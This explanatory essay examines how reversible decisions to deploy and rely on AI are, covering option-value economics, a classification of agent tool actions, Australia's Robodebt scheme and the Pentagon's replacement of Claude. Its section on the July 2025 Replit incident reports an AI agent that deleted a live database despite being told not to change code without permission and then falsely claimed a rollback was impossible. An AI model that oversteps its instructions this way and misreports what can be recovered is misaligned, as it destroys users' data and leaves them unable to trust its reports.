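# How reversible are today's decisions to deploy and rely on AI?

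## What it means to undo a decision about AI

The reversibility of a decision is how fully, how quickly and with how much loss someone can undo it. A company that tries an AI model on a few hundred documents can stop the next day and lose almost nothing, while one that has signed decades of contracts for a data centre can stop only by paying for things it no longer wants. Most decisions to hand work to AI fall between these two, and it can be hard to tell where at the time. Economists have studied reversibility since the 1970s, mostly in decisions about forests and factories, and writers on technology policy took it up soon afterwards. Their concepts apply to AI with little change.

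Suppose an insurer moves its claims handling to an AI model. Forty people used to read the claims, ask for missing papers, decide what to pay and write to the customer. The model now does nearly all of this, and a handful of staff look at the difficult files. If the insurer has regrets a year later, what it has to undo depends on which part of the change it regrets.

Undoing an output means correcting or compensating for one thing an AI system did while the system stays in use. For example, if an insurer's model rejected a claim for water damage that the policy covered, the insurer can reopen the file, pay and apologise. This usually costs little for a single file, but much more if the same mistake affected twenty thousand files before anybody noticed.

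If the model works well but its supplier doubles the price, the insurer can switch supplier by replacing it with a competitor's model. This means rewriting instructions, testing the new model on old claims and connecting it to the payment system. AI continues to do the work, so the insurer doesn't need staff who remember how to assess claims.

Ending reliance is different. To return the work to people, or to an older method without AI, the insurer needs claims handlers, and the forty it used to have now work elsewhere. The firm can probably switch the model off at any time, but it would then lack the staff to handle claims. Making one kind of reversal easier can even make another harder. For example, an insurer with three interchangeable suppliers has little reason to keep paying a claims department in case it loses one of them.

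### Five things to measure

Cost is the obvious measure, and people often count the wrong things in it. The cost of a reversal is what the insurer pays from the moment it decides to go back: recruitment, training, cancellation fees, a few months of running two systems side by side, and the business it loses in the meantime. The money it spent on connecting the model in the first place does not belong here. That is a sunk cost, money already spent that the insurer cannot recover by selling or reusing what it bought, and it is gone whether the insurer stays or leaves. (It did belong in the original decision, before anyone had spent it.)

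The time it takes to reverse a decision runs from the choice to reverse it until the work is back to its former standard. Continuity planners, who set target times for restarting an interrupted activity, have the most developed measures of this time. An earlier period, between when the trouble starts and when somebody notices it, is easy to forget.

Residue is whatever stays changed after a reversal is complete. For example, some customers accepted a wrong refusal and never appealed, and others moved to a rival. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in an OECD manual on cost-benefit analysis, gives a similar example. People can replant a cleared primary forest, and the new one may look just like the old one but have a different ecology. Likewise, a rebuilt claims department might have forty desks and the same organisation chart, but its staff might know much less.

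The state of the fallback is the condition of the people, records, tools and procedures that can do the work when the AI is gone. Of the five measures, it is the one an organisation can check most directly before anything goes wrong. It also changes without anyone deciding to change it, as experienced staff retire and manuals go out of date. If the model handles all the simple claims, junior staff don't learn on them, and the skill pipeline (the sequence of junior work and training that produces experienced staff) stops working.

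Finally, reversibility depends on who has the power to reverse the decision. The insurer can end its contract with the supplier, the supplier can withdraw a model that the insurer would like to keep, and a regulator can order a return to human decisions that neither of them wants. The insurer's customers receive the refusals but cannot end the contract. Even a cheap, quick reversal is of little use to the people who need it if those who can make it have no reason to. On a much larger scale, this is the worry behind "gradual disempowerment", the idea that many separate handovers could add up to a loss of human control that nobody chose.

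### What the ability to go back is worth

Suppose the insurer's finance director weighs each possible future by its probability and automates if the average result is positive. This method treats automating and waiting as equally final, a mistake that two papers from 1974 explain. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to preserve or develop natural land, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. If planners fell a forest this year, they can't bring it back next year, whatever they have since learned about its value. If they leave it standing, they can still fell it later. Henry proved that planners who use the averaging method make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are indifferent to risk and care only about the average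 result.

Quasi-option value is the value of being able to use later information because one has not yet committed irreversibly. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997), written by one of the concept's inventors more than twenty years after its introduction, restates it in a two-period model where the uncertainty is resolved at the start of the second period. The value is the difference between what the decision-maker can expect if she picks the better course after learning the facts and what she can expect if she must pick now, based only on averages. It is never negative, because knowing more before choosing cannot lower the expected result. Fisher remarks that ignoring this value may seem irrational, but that generations of analysts, including himself, have done so.

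In this model, suppose automation gains the insurer 3 million in the first period. In the second period, there is a 0.7 probability that the AI continues to do well and gains the insurer 10 million, and a 0.3 probability that it does badly and loses 8 million, perhaps because a run of wrongful refusals leads to lawsuits. All figures are relative to keeping the old department, so a frictionless return to human staff counts as zero.

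| What the insurer does | First period | Second period, good news (0.7) | Second period, bad news (0.3) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automates and dismisses its claims staff | 3 | 10 | −8 | 7.6 |
| Automates and keeps its claims staff | 3 | 10 | 0 | 10, less the cost of keeping them |
| Automates and can go back at a cost of 5 | 3 | 10 | −5 | 8.5 |
| Waits, and automates only after good news | 0 | 10 | 0 | 7 |

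An insurer that has dismissed its staff must continue with AI in the second period even after bad news, so it expects 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 8 = 4.6 from that period. Adding the 3 from the first period gives 7.6. An insurer that kept its staff stops using AI after bad news, so it expects 0.7 × 10 = 7 from the second period and 10 in total. The ability to go back is therefore worth up to 7 − 4.6 = 2.4. If keeping the staff costs less than that, it is worthwhile, even though there is a 70% chance that the insurer will never need them.

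If going back costs 5, the insurer saves only 3 after bad news, because it pays 5 to escape a loss of 8. Bad news comes three times in ten, so the value of being able to go back falls to 0.3 × (8 − 5) = 0.9. At a cost of 8 the value is zero, because leaving costs as much as staying. The insurer should be willing to spend up to 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 in advance to cut the cost of going back from 5 to zero.

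Waiting, the bottom row of the table, is the option the forest economists had most in mind, but it is the worst choice for this insurer. It avoids the bad outcome but gives up the 3 from the first period. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, states the rule that one should make an irreversible investment only when the loss from deferring it exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting. Here the loss is 3 and the information is worth 2.4, so if the insurer had to choose between waiting and running the model with the department closed, it should close the department. But unlike the forest planner, who cannot both fell a forest and keep it, the insurer can also run the model while keeping the department, at least for a while.

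All of this depends on learning. Fisher states that postponing a decision has no value to someone who will know no more later than now, and OECD lists learning alongside uncertainty and irreversibility as a condition for that value to exist. An insurer that keeps twenty claims handlers but never has them check the model's decisions is paying for an option it will not know when to use. An insurer that waits may not learn much either, since much of the evidence about a model in claims handling comes from using it there. Waiting can also do permanent harm. The OECD chapter gives the example of climate policy, where spending on prevention may be unrecoverable, but the warming that occurs during a delay may be irreversible too. Similarly, an insurer that holds back while its rivals cut their prices could lose customers for good.

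It is unclear how large quasi-option value is outside invented examples. The OECD describes only a few attempts to estimate it. One, a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues (2002), found that uncertainty did justify more conservation, but that this effect mattered much less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as what the forest is worth to the rest of the world. By contrast, when Corrigan and colleagues (2008) surveyed 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the compensation respondents implicitly wanted for giving up the chance to learn more first was over three quarters of what they would pay on average. The first study is a model of land use and the second a small survey, so an insurer could not take its figure from either and would have to work out its own.

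### Why firms that could go back often stay

The worked example also flatters the insurer, which goes back as soon as the news is bad. Real firms seem to be slower. The standard explanation comes from Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, whose book *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994) treats the chance to invest as a call option, the right to buy something at a fixed price without any duty to do so. A firm that invests uses up the option. It can no longer wait and see, and Dixit and Pindyck count that loss as part of the price of investing. Fisher showed that their option value and the environmental economists' quasi-option value come down to the same formula. (OECD, citing later work by Traeger, prefers to call the two distinct but related. For the insurer little hangs on it.)

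Leaving also uses up an option, so the theory applies to reversing a decision as well as making one. In *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, Dixit (1989) studied a firm that pays once to enter a market and again to leave it, while the price of its product changes unpredictably. He found separate trigger prices for entry and exit. The firm enters only when the price is above its running costs plus the interest on the cost of entry, and it leaves only when the price is below its running costs minus the interest on the cost of exit. Between the triggers it stays in or out of the market, as it was before, so an outsider would need to know its history as well as the current price to tell which. Economists call this dependence on history hysteresis, and Dixit's numerical solutions show a significant amount of it even when the sunk costs are small.

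Suppose the insurer would pay 20 million to move to AI and 30 million to move back, with interest at 10 per cent. If it were certain that conditions would not change, it would automate once the model saved more than 2 million a year, and return to people once the model cost more than 3 million a year extra. Uncertainty raises both thresholds, because conditions may reverse and the insurer can't recover what it spends on each move. It could therefore spend years running a model that costs 3 million a year more than its old department would, without making a mistake by its own standards.

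*Investment and Hysteresis* (Dixit, 1992) describes the same pattern among real firms, which stay in business through long operating losses and don't invest until prices are well above their long-run costs. Similarly, an organisation's continued use of an AI model is weak evidence that the model is still the better choice. A change that would have stopped the organisation from adopting AI, such as a higher price or a worse error rate, will often be too small to make it give AI up. The extreme case is lock-in, where leaving costs more than staying, even if another choice would have been better at the start. Increasing returns, where a technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it, can lock in whole industries.

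### Deciding before anyone knows the effects

The probabilities in the worked example were not based on evidence. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that such evidence is normally missing when a technology is new. People can still change the technology easily at that stage, but they do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". This is now known as the Collingridge dilemma. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells his example of the motor car. In 1908 the car's design was easy to change, but no one could foresee the smog or the lead in the petrol. By the time the harms were plain, decades later, a great deal had been built around the car, which made it harder to change.

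The steps that reveal a technology's effects also make it hard to remove. A later legal restatement, *Social Control of Technological Risks*, notes that these effects become evident only as people deploy the technology, scale it up and embed it in social and economic life. In its first month with the model, the insurer still has all forty handlers but doesn't know how the model will cope with a flood of the kind that comes once in fifteen years. It finds out only after such a flood, when the handlers have already left.

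Collingridge thought prediction hopeless, so he worked on the other side of the dilemma and advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. By this he meant that people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, that it does little damage in the meantime, and that they can fix it at little expense. Genus and Stirling's 2018 review of his work, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, draws out some more specific rules. Where nobody knows what a remedy would cost, decision-makers should choose the option with low fixed costs, so that less money is lost if it turns out badly. They should prefer many small units to a few large ones, and be wary of long lead times, heavy capital needs and dependence on specialised infrastructure, which Collingridge found in nuclear power, system-built tower blocks and the American space shuttle. An insurer following this advice would give the model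 windscreen claims first, on a contract it can leave at a month's notice, and keep it away from serious injuries until somebody had compared a few thousand of its decisions with a human handler's.

Croy has a good objection to Collingridge. Making a decision easy to correct costs money, so a decision-maker has to know how much to spend on it. That depends on how likely and how bad the mistakes will be, which Collingridge says nobody can know at an early stage. Mistakes are certain to happen, but they might be trivial, in which case the money spent guarding against them is wasted. When the problem is urgent, it may be reasonable to accept less flexibility. Croy more modestly proposes that at least some of the options under development should be easy to correct, and that people should look for a middle ground where some prediction is possible.

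This objection seems right against Collingridge's strongest claim, that we decide in ignorance. In the example, the insurer decides how much to spend on its fallback by multiplying a probability of 0.3 by a loss of 8 to get 2.4, which requires some estimate of both. The objection is less effective against a weaker version of the view. Genus and Stirling point out that knowledge about a class of similar decisions can prevent big mistakes, even when little is known about the technology at hand. We can learn more in advance about how hard a decision would be to reverse than about how likely we are to need to reverse it. No one can say what AI models will have done to insurance in ten years, but other organisations have closed departments and tried to reopen them, and we can find out how long that took and what they never recovered.

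Collingridge also cared about who corrects errors. He distinguished how easily a particular error can be fixed from how well the wider society can steer a technology at all. He thought competition weakened society's ability to steer, because firms or countries that race each other stop looking at alternatives and put all their effort into improving the same technology. Genus and Stirling fault him for never explaining how to determine who counts as affected, or how those people could get a real say. The insurer's customers, for example, are affected by its decision but have no clear way to influence it.

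### One-way and two-way doors

The simplest classification in common use comes from business. In Amazon's 2015 letter to shareholders, its founder Jeff Bezos divided decisions into one-way doors, which are irreversible or nearly so, and two-way doors, which a company can go back through if it dislikes what it finds. He argued that one-way doors call for slow deliberation and wide consultation, while small groups or individuals with good judgement should decide quickly on two-way doors, which he thought were far more common. His successor, Andy Jassy, repeated the distinction in a later letter.

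Bezos worried mainly that large companies become slow and timid by treating every decision as a one-way door, meaning one that can't be reversed. In a footnote, he adds that companies that habitually make irreversible decisions lightly fail before they get large, so we seldom hear of them. If so, the experience of the surviving companies will make quick decisions look safer than they are.

The distinction between one-way and two-way doors is a useful and easy first way to sort decisions, but the insurer's decision does not fit wholly into either category. The insurer can readily correct a single claim, and it can change supplier with more difficulty. Returning the work to people is a two-way door in the first month and close to a one-way door two or three years later, although nobody at the insurer ever decides to make it so. A manager who labels the decision only once, at the start, will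 choose the label that fits the first month. It would be better to assess each kind of reversal separately and date each answer. For instance, the insurer might record that it can return to human claims handling within six weeks as long as fifteen trained handlers remain on the payroll. Someone should then have to review the decision when the number of trained handlers falls to fifteen.

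## Undoing what an automated system has done

When an insurer pays a claim that it wrongly refused, the customer has still spent three weeks worrying about a flooded kitchen. The payment is compensation, which makes up for the mistake but leaves something changed. Exact restoration, which puts everything back as it was, is rarer and happens mostly inside computers, where someone can copy a file before changing it. The difference matters for AI agents, which are models that act through software tools and can delete records or send messages without a person approving each step.

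### One action by an agent

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), a preprint from Two Much Labs in Singapore, sorts an automated system's actions into five Reversibility Classes. Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to other software. They based each label on the broadest thing the tool can do, assuming the tool works as requested.

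| Class | What going back involves | Example | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside has changed | Reading rows from a database | 333 (62.1%) |
| R1, restorable | Whoever acted can put back the exact earlier state | Saving a new version of some code | 31 (5.8%) |
| R2, compensable | A known further step reaches an acceptable equivalent, at a limited and knowable cost | Creating a database table | 18 (3.4%) |
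| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or effort without a clear limit; changes to access or passwords also belong here | Clearing the list of changes waiting to go into the next version | 39 (7.3%) |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the result or compensate for it | Running any write command on a database | 115 (21.5%) |

An earlier state can be restored exactly only if three conditions hold. Someone must have recorded that state in full, whoever acted must already have the authority to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A log of every change may meet the first condition, but the agent may still lack permission to restore anything. People who have read a message still know what it said after it is deleted, so Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in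 R4.

Of the 203 tools that change something, 115 are in R4 and 31 in R1. These counts don't measure how often agents use each tool. Labelling tools by their broadest effect also raises the number counted as irreversible, since a tool that can run any write command is included even if most people use it mainly for small edits such as correcting spelling.

The labels are also drafts by the people who built the scheme, and their check on them was weak. Sufi was the only reviewer and looked at 150 tools, leaving two unrated for lack of evidence. An AI model proposed almost all of the ratings, and Sufi approved most of them in batches. Of the 148 ratings, 75 matched the draft label, 67 were higher and six were lower. Waghmare and Sufi rightly decline to treat this as a measure of accuracy or of independent agreement. The sample included all 31 tools with a draft label of R1, and only one kept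 that label after the review. Some of the differences came from assumptions about who might have seen the change and who could carry out the recovery, which are two of the three conditions. Claims that a change can be reversed exactly therefore seem to need the most checking.

Waghmare and Sufi also tested some recoveries directly. In one test, an agent edited a file, and a simulated colleague then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit removed both changes in all four versions of the file they tried. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, removed only the agent's edit. When both edits touched the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

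The database test is more worrying. The agent's tool created an empty table, and the simulated colleague added a row to it. The undo step then deleted the table along with the colleague's row. The database now matched its original state exactly, so anyone comparing the two would have judged the recovery perfect. In another test with Git, a widely used program for tracking versions of code, the undo command removed the colleague's later version from the top of the history and left the agent's version in place.

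Waghmare and Sufi ran these tests on a few invented files and databases chosen to probe particular claims, so the results show that such losses can happen but not how often. They also show how much a label depends on preparation. The researchers could reverse changes made with the database-writing tool, which is in R4, when they had saved the old values first. Saving a version of code is in R1, but the standard undo failed to restore everything when the user was halfway through merging two lines of work. Time matters too, because a mistake noticed after a month may have much more later work built on it than one noticed within a minute.

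### A deleted database

In July 2025 an agent from Replit, whose software builds apps from written instructions, deleted live data on executive contacts from an app belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor. Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission, The Register reported in *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025).

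The agent replied that a rollback was impossible because every version of the database was gone, but this was false. In posts reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin announced both the supposed total loss and the discovery that the rollback had worked, both on 18 July. Accounts differ on who recovered the data. Fortune (2025) describes Lemkin recovering it manually, while a report based on the Replit chief executive's version, reprinted in the blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, credits the company.

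The deletion looked irreversible but met the conditions for restoration. Replit had kept an earlier copy, Lemkin could restore it, and deleting a list of contacts discloses nothing. If the agent had emailed all the executives instead, no copy would have helped. For a while Lemkin did not know that he could recover the data, and he had been relying on the agent that deleted it to tell him. A customer who believed the agent might have spent weeks rebuilding a database that could be restored.

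Replit's rollback also had the weakness that Waghmare and Sufi found in their tests. Replit warned in its documentation, quoted by The Stack, that going back to a checkpoint discards every later change, including the user's own edits. Someone who noticed a deletion only after an afternoon of further work would have to give up that work to get the data back.

Afterwards Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced an automatic separation between test and live databases, improvements to the rollback, and a mode in which the agent can only plan. Replit's current guide, *Data recovery*, describes how customers can return a live database to an earlier moment, with seven days of history on one of the company's plans. A customer on that plan who doesn't notice a deletion within seven days can no longer undo it this way.

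### Robodebt

Undoing hundreds of thousands of decisions about people is much harder. One of the best-documented cases is Robodebt, as it is now known, an automated scheme that the Australian government ran between July 2015 and November 2019 to recover welfare overpayments. The scheme used no machine learning. It took a person's annual pay from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported.

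Suppose someone earned $26,000 in the first half of the year (all sums are in Australian dollars), lost the job and then claimed benefits, truthfully reporting no income. Spreading those earnings evenly over the year gives $1,000 for every fortnight, including the thirteen without work, so the person would appear to have concealed $13,000. Unless the person could show otherwise, the government demanded repayment of the benefits that this supposed income would have ruled out. As the Federal Court of Australia set out in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them, partly by deducting money from their later benefits and tax refunds.

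In late 2014, before the scheme started, lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that ministers approved in March 2015 didn't mention averaging. By the end of 2016 critics were publicly attacking the scheme as inaccurate and possibly unlawful. The government paused it in January 2017 to fix some of the problems people were having, then restarted it. The Ombudsman had found in April 2017 that the scheme complied with the law, but the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) concluded that a senior official had intentionally misled him. Averaging ended only after the government's own Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of it broke social security law.

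The government then refunded the money fairly quickly. It had already returned $707.9 million when it agreed to settle a class action in November 2020, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). That was 94 per cent of what it had collected. The settlement came about a year after the government stopped averaging and six years after the first warning. Refunds were possible because the government had records of who had paid what. For most of those six years, the obstacle was that the people who could have stopped the scheme didn't. Individual recipients could appeal, and a tribunal rejected averaging in numerous cases, but the government kept using it against everyone else.

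Returning the money did not finish the job.

| What the government returned or agreed to pay | Amount | When people receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds of money collected | About $751 million | Mostly by November 2020 |
| First settlement, mainly for interest | $112 million, including legal costs | 2022 |
| Second settlement, for harm | Up to $475 million | From October 2026 into 2028 |
| Legal and administrative costs of the second settlement | Up to $73.5 million | Does not go to recipients |

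About 394,000 people were to share the first settlement, according to the Federal Court of Australia, so each would get no more than $284 on average, before legal costs. A royal commission, a powerful form of public inquiry, then uncovered thousands of documents about what officials had known, and two recipients used them to challenge the settlement. Attorney-General Michelle Rowland announced a new settlement in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement* in September 2025, and the court approved it in June 2026.

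The second settlement shows why mass corrections are slow. The administrator has to sort people by whether the government used averaging, whether it took any money and whether a later calculation from proper records produced a smaller debt. Those who repaid an unlawful debt can take a fixed $1,750 without proving anything. People with larger losses can ask for an individual assessment, but Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* gives mid-2028 as the expected start of these payments, more than thirteen years after the lawyers' first warning. The agreement allows up to $60 million for administration alone. Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* reports that about 125,000 people registered for a share. That is less than a third of those who received an unlawful demand, and registration has now closed.

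The total cost depends on what is counted. The government had expected the wider package of welfare measures to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. In the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*, the minister quotes the royal commission's estimate that the scheme instead cost $971 million to implement, run, suspend and wind back, or $565 million after savings. The New Daily (2026) gives a total of more than $2.4 billion. Adding both settlements to the commission's gross figure gives only about $1.6 billion. The difference is close to the size of the refunds, so the New Daily's total may include them. If so, it overstates the public loss, because the government was never entitled to the refunded money.

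Refunds could not undo the worst harm caused by the Robodebt scheme. The royal commission found at least three known suicides as a result of the scheme and was confident there had been others, the BBC reported in *Robodebt*. Rhys Cauzzo died in January 2017, about ten weeks after a debt collection company began pursuing him over $17,000. The government later refunded the debt and reduced it to zero, according to The New Daily (2023). The error is therefore fully corrected in the government's accounts. The second settlement covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after such a death, but the judge who approved it wrote that "no monetary compensation could ever be adequate" for the suffering.

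Waghmare and Sufi designed their classes for software tools, but their rule that the least reversible effect decides the class also fits here. The money that Robodebt took belongs in R2, since the government knew the amounts and could repay them with interest. The demands belong in R4, because hundreds of thousands of people had read them and acted on them, some by going without food. Deciding whether an outcome is reversible, in law or otherwise, first requires deciding whether a refund is enough.

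### Correcting outputs and relying on the system

When the Australian government stopped using income averaging to calculate welfare debts in November 2019, the existing debts stayed on its books and people who had already paid did not get their money back. Switching off a system prevents new outputs but doesn't correct old ones. Someone still has to find the old outputs, work out which were wrong and trace the people affected, and this requires the records of the system that was switched off. An insurer that ends its contract with an AI supplier on bad terms could lose the logs it needs to identify which claims to reopen.

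An organisation can also become good at correcting a system's outputs while depending on the system more. Replit's changes after the deletion were meant to let customers keep using the agent with less risk. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) similarly recommended a legal framework for automated government decisions, with a clear path to review, published rules and a body to audit them. None of its 57 recommendations was to give up automation.

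That seems right, given how much of the damage came from officials who ignored warnings about a bad formula. But the insurer's complaints desk might correct every wrongful refusal within a week while the insurer employs fewer people each year who can assess a claim from scratch. Its speed at correcting refusals would then not show that it could run the claims department without the model.

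## How the Pentagon replaced Claude

An organisation that falls out with its AI supplier may still want to use AI. In 2026 the leaders of the US Department of Defense ordered it to replace Claude, Anthropic's AI model, with rival models. The department announced that it had stopped using Claude 220 days after the first order. Most companies change models in private, so this switch is unusually well documented, although much of the evidence comes from people with a stake in how it went.

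Anthropic's terms of use prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Months of talks failed to resolve the dispute, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On 27 February President Donald Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company six months to hand its military work to another provider, according to Judson, Wingrove and Eastland in *Trump directs US government agencies to stop using Anthropic products*.

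Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, turned this into instructions in a memo of 6 March. CBS News reported in *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* that commanders had 180 days to remove Claude and contractors had the same time to stop using it on defence work. Only Davies could grant exemptions, and she would consider them only for critical work with no viable alternative. The unit requesting one had to submit a plan for limiting the risk.

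| Date in 2026 | Days since the first order | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | 0 | Trump and Hegseth order the removal, with six months to complete it |
| 6 March | 7 | Davies gives commanders and contractors 180 days |
| 26 March | 27 | A federal judge in California rules for Anthropic |
| 8 April | 40 | An appeals court in Washington refuses to suspend the ban |
| 27 August | 181 | Hegseth's six months end, and the California judge again rules for Anthropic |
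| 2 September | 187 | Davies's 180 days end |
| 10 September | 195 | A senior official says about 90% of the move is complete |
| 25 September | 210 | The appeals court upholds the ban |
| 5 October | 220 | The department says it has stopped using Claude |

Two courts heard the dispute because the department had acted against Anthropic under two laws. *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* (Washington Examiner, 2026) contrasted the California judge's sympathy for Anthropic in March with the appeals court's deference to the government in April, during the war with Iran. In August the California judge found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. A month later the appeals court ruled two to one that the department had acted reasonably, according to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (Federal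 Times, 2026).

These rulings affected Claude's chances of returning more than they affected its removal. Even the California judge wrote that the department was free to choose its AI supplier, so a complete victory for Anthropic would not have obliged the Pentagon to keep using Claude. The litigation was still open on 18 November, when the government opposed Anthropic's request for the full appeals court to rehear the case (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

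### What the department had to rebuild

A source close to Palantir, the software company that hosted Claude inside secure military networks, told Scientific American that removing one model and installing another was simple (*How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*). But the Pentagon and its contractors had built a lot around Claude, and much of it did not transfer.

The largest piece was the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for organising intelligence. Analysts use it to go through satellite images and drone footage, among other things. According to BBC sources cited by the Polish broadcaster TVN24 in *Problemy Pentagonu z AI. "Nie można po prostu podłączyć i uruchomić"*, Claude and other language models then helped identify possible targets and prepare one-page reports for superiors. Palantir had negotiated the use of Claude in the second half of 2024. By early 2026 Maven contained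 many prompts and workflows (series of automated tasks) that developers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software, a source told Reuters in a March report carried by Military Times.

Rebuilding is necessary because a prompt that works well with one model may work less well with another. Suppose a model lists every vehicle in a report, and the next step in the workflow plots them on a map. If a new model adds a sentence of explanation above the list, the mapping step may fail. Somebody has to find and fix each such fault, then check that the new model doesn't miss vehicles the old one found.

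Staff had also built their own agents to sift through large amounts of data, and developers told Reuters they would lose these in the move. Such agents are hard to plan for because many offices build them without a central list. The department ordered contractors to assess and report how much they relied on Anthropic, which suggests it did not already know.

A replacement would also have to pass security reviews before anyone could use it on a classified or military network. Joe Saunders, chief executive of the contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. Anthropic's own history makes his estimate plausible. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the company had received its Top Secret facility clearance only after 18 months of vetting, and approvals for its use with sensitive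 unclassified data came separately.

The whole migration took just over seven months, so Saunders's estimate was too high for at least some of the systems. One reason may be that a rival had a head start. Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) mentions that Elon Musk's xAI won approval for classified use in the same week as the ban. Officials also treated the move as urgent and may have shortened or combined reviews that would normally run one after another. If so, seven months isn't a safe estimate for other organisations, because few can tell their own certifiers to hurry.

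Users also had to relearn which mistakes to look for. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that every model makes its own kinds of mistakes. People who had used Claude for months knew which answers to double-check. With a new model, they would keep looking for Claude's errors and might miss the new ones. Budgets don't account for this relearning, which is the greatest burden for the people who had learned to use Claude best.

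In March, Kahn described Claude as sitting on top of existing software, more like a chatbot than an agent acting on its own, and with no connection to weapons. This made it easier to remove, because the underlying systems stayed in place. An organisation whose model runs the process from start to finish would have more to rebuild.

### Conflicting accounts of the disruption

The most favourable account comes from Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the department's negotiations with Anthropic. He told journalists on 10 September that about 90% of the move was complete, that all the Maven work had moved "months ago", and that the transition had "been great" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In the same remarks, he said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster. In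 October Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said on CBS that the change had not hampered operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*).

Both men had reasons to describe the move as easy. Michael was defending a ban he had helped bring about, which was still before the courts. Palantir holds Maven-related contracts potentially worth more than $1 billion, and its customers will want to hear that its platform doesn't depend on any one model. Michael's 90% is also hard to interpret, because Vincent's article doesn't say whether he was counting systems, users or tasks. If the department moved the simple uses first, the last 10% could have required a large share of the work.

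In March, staff and contractors had given Reuters a very different account. One official said people were now doing some of Claude's former tasks by hand, with tools such as Microsoft Excel, and called the change wasteful. Developers were frustrated at losing Claude Code, and a contractor complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Most of these people were anonymous, and many preferred Claude, so they had an interest too. They were also speaking in the first weeks, when Claude was being phased out and its replacements weren't ready. On 17 March, Bloomberg Government reported in *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) that the department's AI chief expected to need more than a month even to start moving the Iran operations to another model.

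Differences in timing could therefore explain much of the disagreement. Work may have slowed in March and recovered by September, as Palantir rebuilt its workflows and the rival companies released better models. The early losses would still be real, but nobody seems to have measured them. Saunders called the cost of replacement substantial, but neither he nor the officials gave a figure.

The accounts of Maven are harder to reconcile. *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that the department was still testing replacements for classified systems on 8 June, so if Michael was right, Maven moved during the summer. The BBC's sources described Claude as part of Maven. They said that it had supported operations against Iran and that the department was still using it for intelligence work in the week before the announcement of 5 October. Use that late is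 consistent with Michael's figure, which left a tenth of the work to move, but it is hard to square with his claim that all of Maven had moved long before. His statement about Maven is doubtful on the public evidence, though he might have meant only Palantir's standard workflows and not everything that analysts did alongside them.

The end date is more certain. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the department had "ceased the use of Anthropic products". This was 39 days after Hegseth's deadline and 33 days after the one in Davies's memo. The department hasn't explained the delay. Exemptions could account for it, and so could the war, which began the day after Hegseth set his deadline and gave commanders a strong reason to keep a tool that worked.

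Some of the delay was deliberate. Reuters found staff who were replacing Claude as slowly as they could because they were still building workflows with it. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly, hoping the government and Anthropic would settle. This resembles the reasoning behind quasi-option value. If the order had a fair chance of being withdrawn, an office that dismantled its Claude workflows at once might have to rebuild them. Contractors faced the same choice between moving quickly to a rival and removing Claude in a way that would let them bring it back.

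The 220 days therefore include technical work, security reviews, wartime caution and foot-dragging, so they don't show how fast a willing organisation could have replaced Claude. They also measure how long it took to remove Claude, which isn't quite the same as how long the work took to return to its former standard. Some teams may have reached that standard earlier, and others may not have reached it yet.

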